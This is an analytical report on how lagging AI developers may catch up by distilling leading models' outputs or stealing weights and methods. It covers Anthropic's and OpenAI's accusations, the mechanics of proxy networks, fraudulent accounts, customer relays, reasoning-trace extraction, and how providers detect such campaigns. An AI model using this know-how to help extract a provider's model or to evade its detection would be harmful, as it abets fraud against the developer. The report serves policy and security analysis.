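Epoch therefore looked for cases that covered a wider range of skills. Olmo 3, an open model from an American research institute, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training method, so Epoch treats six-fold as an upper limit on the reduction due to distillation. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer weights than the models they were distilled from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of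 the time. But the mini models do noticeably worse on questions that depend on recalling facts. OpenAI can also use the full output probabilities of the larger models, which an outsider can't.

The Olmo figure is in tokens and the mini figure is in weights, and neither converts neatly into computing power. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a ten-fold gap in computing power by a factor of several but doesn't close it. If distillation made computing power go four times as far, for example, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power would perform as if it had two-fifths.

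SCSP acknowledges that benchmark results alone can't show how much of a Chinese developer's progress is its own and how much came from distillation.

### What 16 million exchanges could be worth

Anthropic's first detailed accusation gives some idea of the quantities involved. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counted more than 16 million exchanges in three campaigns. Writing in Interconnects, Lambert took the two larger campaigns, with about 16.4 million exchanges between them, and assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens:

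16.4 million × 10,000 = 164 billion tokens

16.4 million × 25,000 = 410 billion tokens

Lambert estimates that the two campaigns could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, or 7.5 to 20 times as much as the 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. He thinks that making such a set ten times larger would be very reasonable, and that this much data could meaningfully improve a model.

The estimate probably overstates the amount of usable training data. Nobody outside the companies knows how long the exchanges are. An agent also typically resends the whole session with each new request, so adding up full exchanges counts the same text many times. Some requests are for cleaning or grading and yield no new answers to copy. If half of the tokens are repeats and one exchange in ten ends up in a training set, the usable data shrinks to between 7.5 and 20 billion tokens, no more than Olmo 3's.

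That would still be enough to matter, since DeepSeek's Qwen students needed only about 4 billion tokens. A token count can also overstate the effect. Lambert expects the smallest of the three campaigns, at 150,000 exchanges, to have had a negligible effect. Yet by his assumptions it yielded 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, at the high end almost as many as DeepSeek used for those students. The difference is that DeepSeek had 800,000 selected examples on chosen subjects.

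The later campaigns were much larger. Anthropic's September report counts over 151 million exchanges in the biggest one, which would be 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens on Lambert's assumptions. Even a small fraction of that is more than a fine-tuning set normally holds, so a copier's main problem at this scale is choosing which answers to keep.

### Small students and unexpected teachers

A student model needs enough capacity to reproduce its teacher's abilities. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes experiments in which the teacher was a system that splits a problem into branches and calls a model between 3 and 85 times to solve it. A student with 1.7 billion weights performed worse than this teacher whatever the researchers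 tried, including longer training and different mixtures of data. Increasing the number of calls almost always improved the teacher but did not reliably improve the student. A student with 4 billion weights outperformed the teacher.

Size is less of an obstacle for a company that trains very large models of its own. But choosing a teacher is harder than it looks, because the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Guha and colleagues found that QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, was a better teacher for their student model than DeepSeek-R1, even though R1 scored higher on the tests. Raoof and colleagues found the same for agents.

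*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained three copies of one tiny model, each with a different teacher and everything else the same. The student of a reasoning model scored 75.1 at writing summaries, compared with 71.0 for a second student. That second student was the best of the three at classifying articles, scoring 66.3 against 55.3 and 57.8. No teacher was best at everything, so a copier that wants a broad range of skills may need several teachers.

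Nobody has fully explained why strong models can be poor teachers, but a student may learn most easily from reasoning that it could almost have produced itself. *MOPD* (2026) found that training was stable only when teacher and student had the same origin. QwQ-32B and the students it taught well all belong to Alibaba's Qwen family.

Lambert reports that the main open projects have struggled to switch to stronger teachers. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a fine-tuning set that still relied on QwQ-32B to write missing traces. Some American companies also learn from Chinese models. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Thinking Machines began fine-tuning its Inkling model with data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If an open-weight model is often the better teacher, a leading closed model's answers are less essential than its ability suggests, though they would still be valuable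 in subjects where no open model is good enough.

### Does reinforcement learning make distillation obsolete?

Lambert argues that distillation is becoming less important because reinforcement learning now contributes a larger share of a model's final performance. Another model's attempts are a poor substitute for the student model's own because the student would rarely have made them. Collecting a leader's answers therefore doesn't spare a lagging developer the computation that reinforcement learning requires.

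There is a good reason to distil first all the same. Reinforcement learning makes no progress on a task that the student never completes. If a student succeeds once in a thousand tries, its chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is

1 − 0.999¹⁶ = 1.6%

If imitation raises the student's success rate to 5%, the chance becomes 56%. A modest amount of copied data can therefore let the student start improving by itself on many tasks. Lambert agrees that distillation probably helps most when a model enters a new field, such as research-level physics.

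A developer can also get past this point without a teacher. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, by reinforcement learning alone. It learned to reason well, although its writing was hard to read and mixed languages. A developer could also sample many attempts, keep the few good ones and train on those, though this takes more computing. For smaller models, distillation worked better in 2025. DeepSeek reported that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47% on AIME after reinforcement learning alone and 72.6% after distillation from R1.

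Newer methods blur the line between the two kinds of training. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempt and the teacher scores every token of it, usually by

score = log p(teacher) − log p(student)

where each p is the probability that the model in question gives to the token the student has just written. A positive score means that the teacher favours the token more than the student does, so training makes it more likely. The student gets feedback on each step, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning may give one mark for a whole attempt. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3 compared the methods on a small model. Plain imitation reached 55% on AIME and on-policy distillation reached 74.4%, with about a tenth of the computing that reinforcement learning needed.

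Laggards use this method heavily, mostly with their own models as teachers. A developer trains separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields, then distils them into one. In *MOPD*'s main experiment, this closed 91 to 95% of the gap between the student and its specialist teachers in every field. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5 among the models whose developers have adopted the method. Heavy use of distillation in this technical sense doesn't by itself show whether these companies copy their rivals.

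The token-by-token method needs the teacher's probabilities, so a copier can't use it on a closed model. But the teacher's text alone can still guide the student's own attempts. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies methods that collect several of the teacher's replies to a prompt and use them to judge what the student writes. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the student could consult a stronger model during training but was tested without it.

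| Training method | Final score |
|---|---|
| Consult the teacher, then score the student's own attempts | 59.8 |
| Consult the teacher, then imitate the resulting replies | 55.4 |
| Learn only from the student's own unaided successes | 52.1 |
| Consult the teacher during reinforcement learning, without distillation | 47.5 |

With the teacher's help, the student scored 7.7 points higher than it did by learning only from its own successes. Plain imitation produced less than half of that gain. So Lambert is right that a rival's outputs can't replace a student's own attempts, but an outside teacher can make those attempts more productive. However, the copier has to keep querying the teacher throughout training, whereas plain imitation needs only a stored set of answers. Lambert thinks this is unaffordable with the strongest models.

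The spread of reinforcement learning may also change what lagging developers want from leading ones. Much of the difficulty now is building varied practice tasks with checks that the student model can't cheat, and a strong coding model can help write them. Anthropic alleges that at least one company used Claude to develop its reinforcement learning environments. No public experiment has measured how much this kind of help is worth.

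Anthropic thinks distillation transfers much more ability than Lambert thinks it does. It reports that, in its own research, distillation brought significant gains in coding, reasoning and agent tasks with fewer exchanges than the accused companies had collected. It also found that the gains could extend to dangerous skills that the copied exchanges barely covered. Anthropic doesn't give scores, the sizes of the student models or the number of exchanges, so outsiders can't check how large the gains were. It also has a commercial interest in keeping competitors away from Claude's outputs. Lambert has an interest too, because he relies on synthetic data to build open models.

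Both could be right because they measure different things. In a hypothetical case, a student model scores 20 on a test. Fine-tuning on a leading model's answers raises its score to 45, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 65. Without those answers, reinforcement learning alone would have raised it to 60. An experiment that stops after fine-tuning would measure a gain of 25 points, but the finished model is only 5 points better than it would have been without the answers. The developer may also have saved months of work, which neither number measures.

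The published experiments mostly resemble the first measurement. They support Anthropic's claim that a fairly small number of exchanges can produce a large immediate gain. They are much weaker evidence that distillation accounts for a large part of a finished model such as Kimi K3, and on that point Lambert's argument is stronger.

### Can a student pass its teacher?

A student can surpass its teacher, although copying one teacher perfectly would only make it equal. It may start out larger or better trained than the teacher, as the 4-billion-parameter student did, or it may combine the strengths of several teachers. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a student that matched or beat its best specialist teacher in most fields.

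Selecting among the teacher's answers can also help. A teacher that solves a problem one time in ten will solve it at least once in 16 tries about 81% of the time. A developer that can recognise the correct solution can train on that one alone, so the student trains on better answers than the teacher usually produces. Guha and colleagues gained nothing from filtering answers, which suggests that the effect is often small in plain fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning is not limited by a teacher's ability, since it rewards success whether or not any teacher could have achieved it.

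In April 2026 a White House memorandum said that models built by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) disputes this, using a private hacking test in which a model must find and exploit ten real vulnerabilities, including one at a large American bank. Zhipu's GLM 5.1 did better than Claude Opus 4.6, the model it allegedly learned from. Zhipu could not have tuned its model to the vulnerabilities, because none of them was public.

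The result doesn't show that GLM 5.1 got its hacking skill from Claude. If anything, a student model that beats its supposed teacher must have learned part of what it knows elsewhere. Lebovic also found that two newer American models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, still outperformed GLM 5.1.

A laggard's model can easily surpass the model it was distilled from and still trail the leader's newest one, because collecting answers, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning take time, and the leader releases new models in the meantime. Lambert thinks that Claude Fable 5, which came out five weeks before Kimi K3, was probably released too late to have contributed anything to K3's training.

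## What would stolen weights add, and have any been taken?

Stealing the weights would remove that delay. A thief could run the leader's newest model within days, even one that the leader had never released. As of early December 2026, no theft of a leading closed model's weights is publicly known. The known incidents involve either weights that a developer had already shared with some outsiders, or training secrets, source code and internal messages.

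### What a thief gains over a distiller

| | Distilled outputs | Stolen weights | Stolen training methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the laggard gains | Part of a released model's ability | The full ability of one model, released or not | Better results from every model it trains afterwards |
| Time before it benefits | Months | Days | Months |
| What it still needs | A good base model and chips for training | Chips for running the model | Chips, data and engineers for training |
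| What ends the advantage | The leader blocks access or releases a better model | The leader releases a better model | Other companies discover or publish the same methods |

The standard work on the subject, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by the American research organisation RAND, concludes that a thief who had a model's weights would need only its architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that the weights fit into, and enough computing power to run it. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might work it out from them. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. The figures are old, but training a leading model is still expensive, and theft still avoids that expense.

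A thief could also use the stolen model as a teacher. The thief could read the output probabilities and reasoning traces that the leader hides from customers, which would make possible the stricter forms of distillation that an API rules out. The leader could not see the requests, charge for them or block them.

Theft therefore changes both sides of the rule for when copying is worthwhile. The drawback of depending on the leader almost disappears, because the leader can't take back a stolen file the way it can close an account. The likely penalty rises, since breaking into a company's servers is a crime in most countries. A company that sold the stolen model openly would also let others compare it with the original. A state agency that uses the model in private has much less to fear from either prosecution or comparison.

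The advantage from stolen weights shrinks as the leader improves. At the recent pace on Epoch AI's index, a stolen copy would fall behind by a little over one point a month. A company that was six months behind before the theft would be six months behind again after half a year, unless it could build on what it took. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". That estimate seems too high while the gap in general ability is only four to eight months.

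A distiller can renew its advantage more easily than a thief can. Anthropic says it released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours. A thief would have to break in again, perhaps after the leader had noticed the first theft and tightened its security.

### How far a fixed stock of chips goes

A stolen model does no work without chips to run it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a laggard has 16,000 chips and that each running copy of the model needs 16 of them. Each copy writes 2,000 tokens a second, and an average task takes 2 million tokens. One copy then completes

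2,000 × 86,400 seconds ÷ 2,000,000 = 86.4 tasks a day

The laggard also needs chips to train its own next model, and the stolen model may run slowly on chips the leader didn't design it for. The table shows how much work is left.

| Chips running the model | Copies | Tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| All 16,000 | 1,000 | 86,400 |
| 4,000, with the rest kept for training | 250 | 21,600 |
| 4,000, at half speed | 250 | 10,800 |
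| A leader with ten times as many chips, also keeping three-quarters for training | 2,500 | 216,000 |

In the third case, the thief has the same model as the leader but gets a twentieth as much work out of it. That would be plenty for a research team, or for an intelligence agency with a few important targets, but not enough to take many of the leader's customers. The value of a theft therefore depends heavily on whether the thief has a few very valuable tasks or millions of ordinary ones.

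A company that serves the public can still benefit from stolen weights when chips are scarce. If its own model needs as many chips per copy as the stolen one, it can switch and give its existing customers better answers without using more chips, though it can't serve more customers.

### When methods are worth more than weights

Training methods make a laggard's chips go further. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended RAND's earlier work from weights to methods. They cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. If that rate still holds, a laggard that is m months behind in its methods and steals the missing ones gets

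2^(m/8)

times as much from each chip it trains with. Eight months of methods would double the value of its chips, and a year's worth would multiply it by 2.8. The gain also carries over to every later model, whereas stolen weights are a single model that ages.

For example, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider a thief who had stolen reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers, before its inventors published it. The thief would have gained no model, but could have made every language model they later trained much more usable.

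Methods are worth little to a developer without the computing power to use them. If a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power doubled its efficiency, it would perform as if it had a fifth, which is enough to compete. A company with a thousandth would rise only to the equivalent of a five-hundredth and still could not train a leading model, so stolen weights would be its only way to have one. Methods are most attractive to a laggard that has enough chips for a large training run but fewer than the leader, as the main Chinese developers do. DeepSeek got its results with about a tenth of the usual computing, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute partly to better methods. Those results show how far methods can make up for chips, whether or not the methods were stolen.

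Methods are also much harder to guard than weights. A model with 2 trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 4 terabytes. If its owner limited data leaving the building to one megabyte a second, copying the file would take 46 days. A method may fit into a few sentences. Participants in a RAND workshop said even the attention mechanism, the central idea behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. The 20 experts RAND consulted thought attackers at every level, including amateurs, could exploit careless or disloyal staff.

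Methods that spread easily are easier to steal, but there is also less reason to steal them, because many reach lagging developers legally anyway. The methods most worth stealing are those that don't spread so easily, such as a complete training system with tens of thousands of lines of code.

Weights become more valuable once AI does much of AI research. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect a leading model's value to come increasingly from the research it does inside the company, and less from what customers pay for it. Whoever steals such a model can use it to do their own research.

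Suppose a laggard is six months behind, and the leader uses its AI to make three months' worth of ordinary progress every month. Without that help, the laggard makes one month's worth, so after half a year it is 18 months behind. If it instead steals the model at the start, it catches up immediately. It has fewer chips to run the AI on, so it makes only two months' worth of progress each month, and half a year later it is six months behind. The theft has reduced its lag by 12 months, twice the original gap, and the benefit is still growing. Under these conditions, the warning about losing years of advantage would be much more plausible.

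### What has leaked, and what people have stolen

RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and copies soon spread across the internet. In January 2024 a model called "Miqu" appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. In both cases the developer had chosen to share the weights with outsiders. A public leak also gives no lagging developer an advantage over the others, since all of them can use the weights.

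Intruders have gained access to things other than weights at leading developers. A 2026 commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, notes that in 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a restricted-release model, through a contractor's access. The group could send requests to the model, which is much less than holding its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems.

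Companies also lose secrets by accident. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) records that a packaging error exposed 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. The code shows how the assistant directs the model, which could help a rival build a similar product, but it contains no weights.

The most important prosecution concerns methods. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI material between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded his own. Prosecutors said he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's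 technology.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that a federal judge threw out part of the verdict on 20 August. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* explains that the judge upheld the theft conviction but acquitted Ding of espionage, because the evidence didn't prove that he had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

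In October the State Department nevertheless sanctioned five Chinese entities, including Ding's company and the investment firm MiraclePlus. At the time, China Money Network still described Ding as convicted of espionage. Beijing strongly opposed the sanctions (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026). Ding is appealing against what remains of his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

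Ding's case is good evidence that an insider can take valuable methods from a leading developer. The theft went on for almost a year, even though the judge considered it feeble, and Ding was arrested 22 months after it began. The case offers little evidence that theft helps laggards catch up, because no competitive model is known to have come from his start-up. American companies accuse one another of similar conduct. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a departing engineer over alleged theft of its secrets and then sued OpenAI, which denied wrongdoing.

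### How much the silence proves

A theft of weights could have happened without becoming public. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most advanced intruders go unnoticed for years. A developer that discovered a theft might also keep quiet about it.

If q is the chance, before looking at the public record, that a theft has taken place, and h is the chance that such a theft would stay secret, then the chance of a hidden theft after hearing of none is

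qh / (qh + 1 − q)

Suppose q is 20%. If a theft would stay secret 80% of the time, the absence of public reports lowers the estimate only to 17%. If it would stay secret 20% of the time, the estimate falls to 5%. The first case is more like a state agency that uses the model privately, and the second is more like a company that builds products on it. The absence of reports is therefore fairly good evidence that no lagging company is selling a stolen leading model, but weak evidence about whether intelligence agencies have one.

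The behaviour of the lagging companies supports the same conclusion. Their models have stayed months behind the leader's rather than suddenly catching up. If Anthropic's accusations are correct, several of these companies also sent Claude many millions of requests, at considerable cost and risk. A company that already had Claude's weights could have sent those requests to its own copy.

### How well leaders guard their weights

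RAND's framework assigns a developer a security level according to the strongest attackers the developer could probably stop. Each level includes all the protections of the levels below it. RAND based the levels on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies.

| Security level | Attackers it can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random |
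| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states |

The experts agreed fairly well about what weaker attackers can do but much less about the strongest, so the upper levels are more speculative. RAND offers the levels as guidance and doesn't certify anyone.

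A lagging company that acts alone, with hired spies or a recruited insider, belongs at the third level. If its government helps, the attack moves up to the fourth or fifth. Thiergart and colleagues describe the attacker at SL5 as equivalent to about 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. That budget is twice what independent development cost in the earlier worked example, so no company would pay it to save money on a single model. A state might pay it for military or political reasons. RAND adds that state agencies reuse their tools, so one more operation costs them much less than the full budget.

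Outsiders cannot say with confidence which level each developer has reached. Lisa Thiergart, the SL5 draft's lead author, said in a talk titled *Security* that no one states this publicly, and that some weights were still on researchers' own laptops, although this was becoming less common. RAND's second level (SL2) already requires a developer to keep weights only on servers, so any developer that allowed them on laptops fell short of it.

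Outsiders' estimates of leading developers' security have risen. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a critical review written during an earlier generation of models, found Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 credible and guessed that OpenAI was slightly above that level. It also criticized Anthropic for narrowing its own security standard just before having to meet it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* now puts the leading developers at roughly SL3. If so, their weights are reasonably safe from a rival company but exposed to a determined state. That could explain why accused companies have turned to distillation, which doesn't require a break-in.

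Methods are probably less well protected than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a developer might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its methods only at the second, if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. Strictly protecting methods also disrupts everyday research more than strictly protecting weights does. To protect methods at the upper levels, a developer would have to divide its researchers into groups that can't share their work, and restrict their travel.

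The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft standard, wants leading developers to be able to reach the fifth level by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft. The standard would keep the most sensitive models on networks with no outside connection, in specially built facilities that take years to plan. The group is unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. A model that customers use over the internet is also hard to isolate, so the standard suits a developer's internal research models better than the ones it sells.

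### Theft in "AI 2027" and in simulation games

Theft of weights is much more common in scenarios than in the public record. In "AI 2027", a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, China steals the weights of a leading American company's research model early in 2027. Chinese officials first consider whether to take the current model or wait for a better one, since a stolen model becomes outdated but the company may improve its security in the meantime. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites the scenario to illustrate how leaked weights can wipe out a safety advantage.

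Players in unscripted simulation games also choose to steal. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which teams play governments and technology companies racing to build radically transformative AI. Theft of weights or algorithms was among the most common events across the games. Teams also often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, perhaps because theft kept closing the gaps between them, though other features of the game could also explain this.

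These results come from the recollections of the game's three lead facilitators and group weights and algorithms together. Players caught stealing don't go to prison or lose customers, so games probably exaggerate how often people would steal. The games are better evidence about motives. Players acting as governments in an AI race regularly decide that theft is worthwhile, which suggests that the incentive is easy to see and doesn't depend on one author's plot.

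A written scenario is even weaker evidence, because its writers decide what happens. A story of ten events, each 90% likely given the ones before it, has only a 35% chance of coming true in full. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) lists a foreign theft of weights among three emergencies that the American government should prepare for, and describes its method as dealing in "*plausibility*, not *certainty*". Scenarios are useful for asking what a theft would lead to and whether anyone is ready for it. In "AI 2027", a state steals a model that does AI research, which combines the most capable kind of thief with the most valuable kind of weights. The thefts that courts and companies have documented are more modest, and mostly involve insiders, and methods rather than weights.

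## What is the evidence that lagging developers distil from leaders?

The public record on distillation is much fuller than the record on theft. Since early 2025, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the American government have accused Chinese companies of distillation, often with names, dates and figures. But almost all of the evidence comes from the accusers, and outsiders can check very little of it.

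### The accusations from January 2025 to June 2026

OpenAI began complaining privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026 it sent a memo to the House of Representatives committee on competition with China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American developers. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes OpenAI as saying that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through outside services that hid where the requests came from, and that DeepSeek employees had written software to collect outputs automatically for distillation. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

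If the charges are true, some DeepSeek employees intended to distil. The charges don't establish how much data the company collected or which of its models it trained on that data.

In the same month, Google described an attack on its Gemini models that involved 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare, an online journal of law and national security. On 23 February, Anthropic disclosed that it had linked about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to more than 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax.

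Moonshot and MiniMax mostly wanted to copy Claude's coding and agent skills. DeepSeek wanted to copy its reasoning, but also had Claude grade answers and write censorship-safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek used the rewritten questions to train its own models to steer away from forbidden subjects, a purpose that would have nothing to do with catching up.

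The White House also made an accusation on 23 April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, had sent federal agencies a memo accusing actors based mostly in China of distilling American models through proxy accounts.

In a 10 June letter to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee, Anthropic accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. The alleged extraction involved more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Alibaba did not immediately comment.

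### What the September figures count

In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers of distillation and gave counts for five of them. The daily averages in the table are each count divided by the number of days it covers.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
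| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The five counts cover periods ranging from two weeks to three months, so their total of about 190 million means little. For example, DeepSeek's count is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high.

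The count in the June letter about Alibaba overlaps with the later count by five weeks, so the two can't be added together. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, Alibaba sent at least 122 million exchanges between 6 June and the end of July. That is about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the period the letter covers. Either the daily rate more than tripled after Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic later recognised more of the traffic as Alibaba's.

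Totals that circulate in Washington mix such figures. SCSP's October paper has a headline count of at least 44.8 million exchanges, which combines the February disclosure with the June letter and leaves out the September report. SCSP warns that the figures are unverified allegations by providers and cover different periods.

DeepSeek's alleged use of Claude grew the most. Its 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks are about 80 times the number Anthropic attributed to it in February. The February disclosure gave no dates, so the rate of growth is unknown. Much of the later traffic may have come from DeepSeek's customers.

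### Customers who thought they were using Kimi or DeepSeek

According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if its own Kimi model had written them. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. It saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them for training.

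Anthropic says DeepSeek looked for customer requests that came from certain coding tools, including Anthropic's own Claude Code, and passed some of them to Claude Opus. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model, then replayed their saved conversations through Claude to produce training data. Most of this activity began near the end of a free trial of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial to collect developers' requests.

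Relaying gives a laggard free, realistic prompts from its paying customers, which it can't easily write itself. Lambert considers good prompts the hardest part of a fine-tuning set to obtain. Relaying also gives those customers better answers without using the laggard's own chips. Some of the exchanges Anthropic counted therefore both supplied training data and served customers, and some may have only served customers. Moonshot's relays averaged 30,000 a day in the ten-day period, or about 12% of its overall daily average, so if that period was typical, most of its traffic didn't come from relays.

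The customers lost privacy because their data went to an American company. One user, who Anthropic believes is connected with the Chinese military, submitted surveillance footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. A computer administrator working with data from a Russian agency linked to the Ministry of Defence exposed live passwords for a government database. Both apparently thought they were using a Chinese model.

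Anthropic doesn't explain how it knows that Moonshot and DeepSeek did the forwarding. An intermediary could have served Claude in place of Kimi without Moonshot's knowledge, although it would have had little reason to use a more expensive model. The accusation is easier to test than most. Kimi is open-weight, so a customer could run it independently and compare its answers with those from Moonshot's own service. A similar test of DeepSeek would have to use the right coding tools, since ordinary chat users were apparently unaffected.

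If Anthropic is right, people who evaluated Kimi or DeepSeek through the companies' own services may sometimes have been evaluating Claude. Tests that used the downloaded weights don't have this problem.

### How the accusers trace requests to a company

Anthropic first looks for groups of accounts that behave alike. In February, it said DeepSeek's accounts sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Anthropic then uses internet addresses and the technical data attached to each request to link the group to a company. It says it used this data to trace accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and that the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, the timing of the requests also fitted the company's published product plans. In some cases, other providers had seen the same actors on their own systems.

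The number of exchanges per account is often not enough to identify distillation. At Alibaba's peak, about 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each, which few human users could match. But Xiaomi's 400,000 exchanges came from more than 1,500 accounts over 20 days, or about 13 a day each, and Moonshot's relays averaged fewer than six. A busy programmer could send that many requests, so Anthropic must have relied on other signs.

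Proxy services make it harder to tell which company sent a request. In February, one proxy network was running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixing distillation with unrelated customers' requests. In its September report, Anthropic found that some accounts in one of Alibaba's two main pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Dividing the traffic between companies therefore involves judgement. As SCSP notes, using such a proxy doesn't by itself prove that a customer is distilling.

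The accusers also have to show that a company used the answers for training. A developer comparing its own model with Claude also sends large batches of repetitive requests. Running a 10,000-question test 16 times takes 160,000 exchanges, slightly more than the number attributed to DeepSeek in February. The content of the requests is better evidence than their number. DeepSeek's prompts told Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers it had already completed, which would be useful for training a student model but not for scoring a test.

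Some of the accused companies may have revealed their purpose. Anthropic says SenseTime, another Chinese developer, used Claude to write its distillation software and to monitor training runs. SenseTime also bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, which would not show up as its own traffic. MiniMax allegedly set up a proxy service through a shell company. Anthropic infers that the service existed to harvest conversations, because it offered only American models and none of MiniMax's own. That suspicion is reasonable, but a company could also run such a service to make money.

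Anthropic has not published the logs behind these conclusions, so outsiders cannot check how it counted, whether a researcher was acting on their employer's instructions, or whether a given answer ended up in a released model.

Users have noticed that some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude. Lambert attributes this to fine-tuning on Claude's text, probably its reasoning traces in particular. But because of the relays, a customer of Moonshot or DeepSeek could have been talking to the real Claude. A downloaded model that identifies itself as Claude must have learned to do so in training, though the training data might have come from published conversations.

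### What the accusers stand to gain

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and the Chinese models are often much cheaper. CyberScoop reports that leading American developers have pressed policymakers to make copying harder. Anthropic also supports export controls on chips, and it defended those controls in its February disclosure of the campaigns. It argued that if Chinese progress depends heavily on American models, that progress isn't evidence that the controls have failed.

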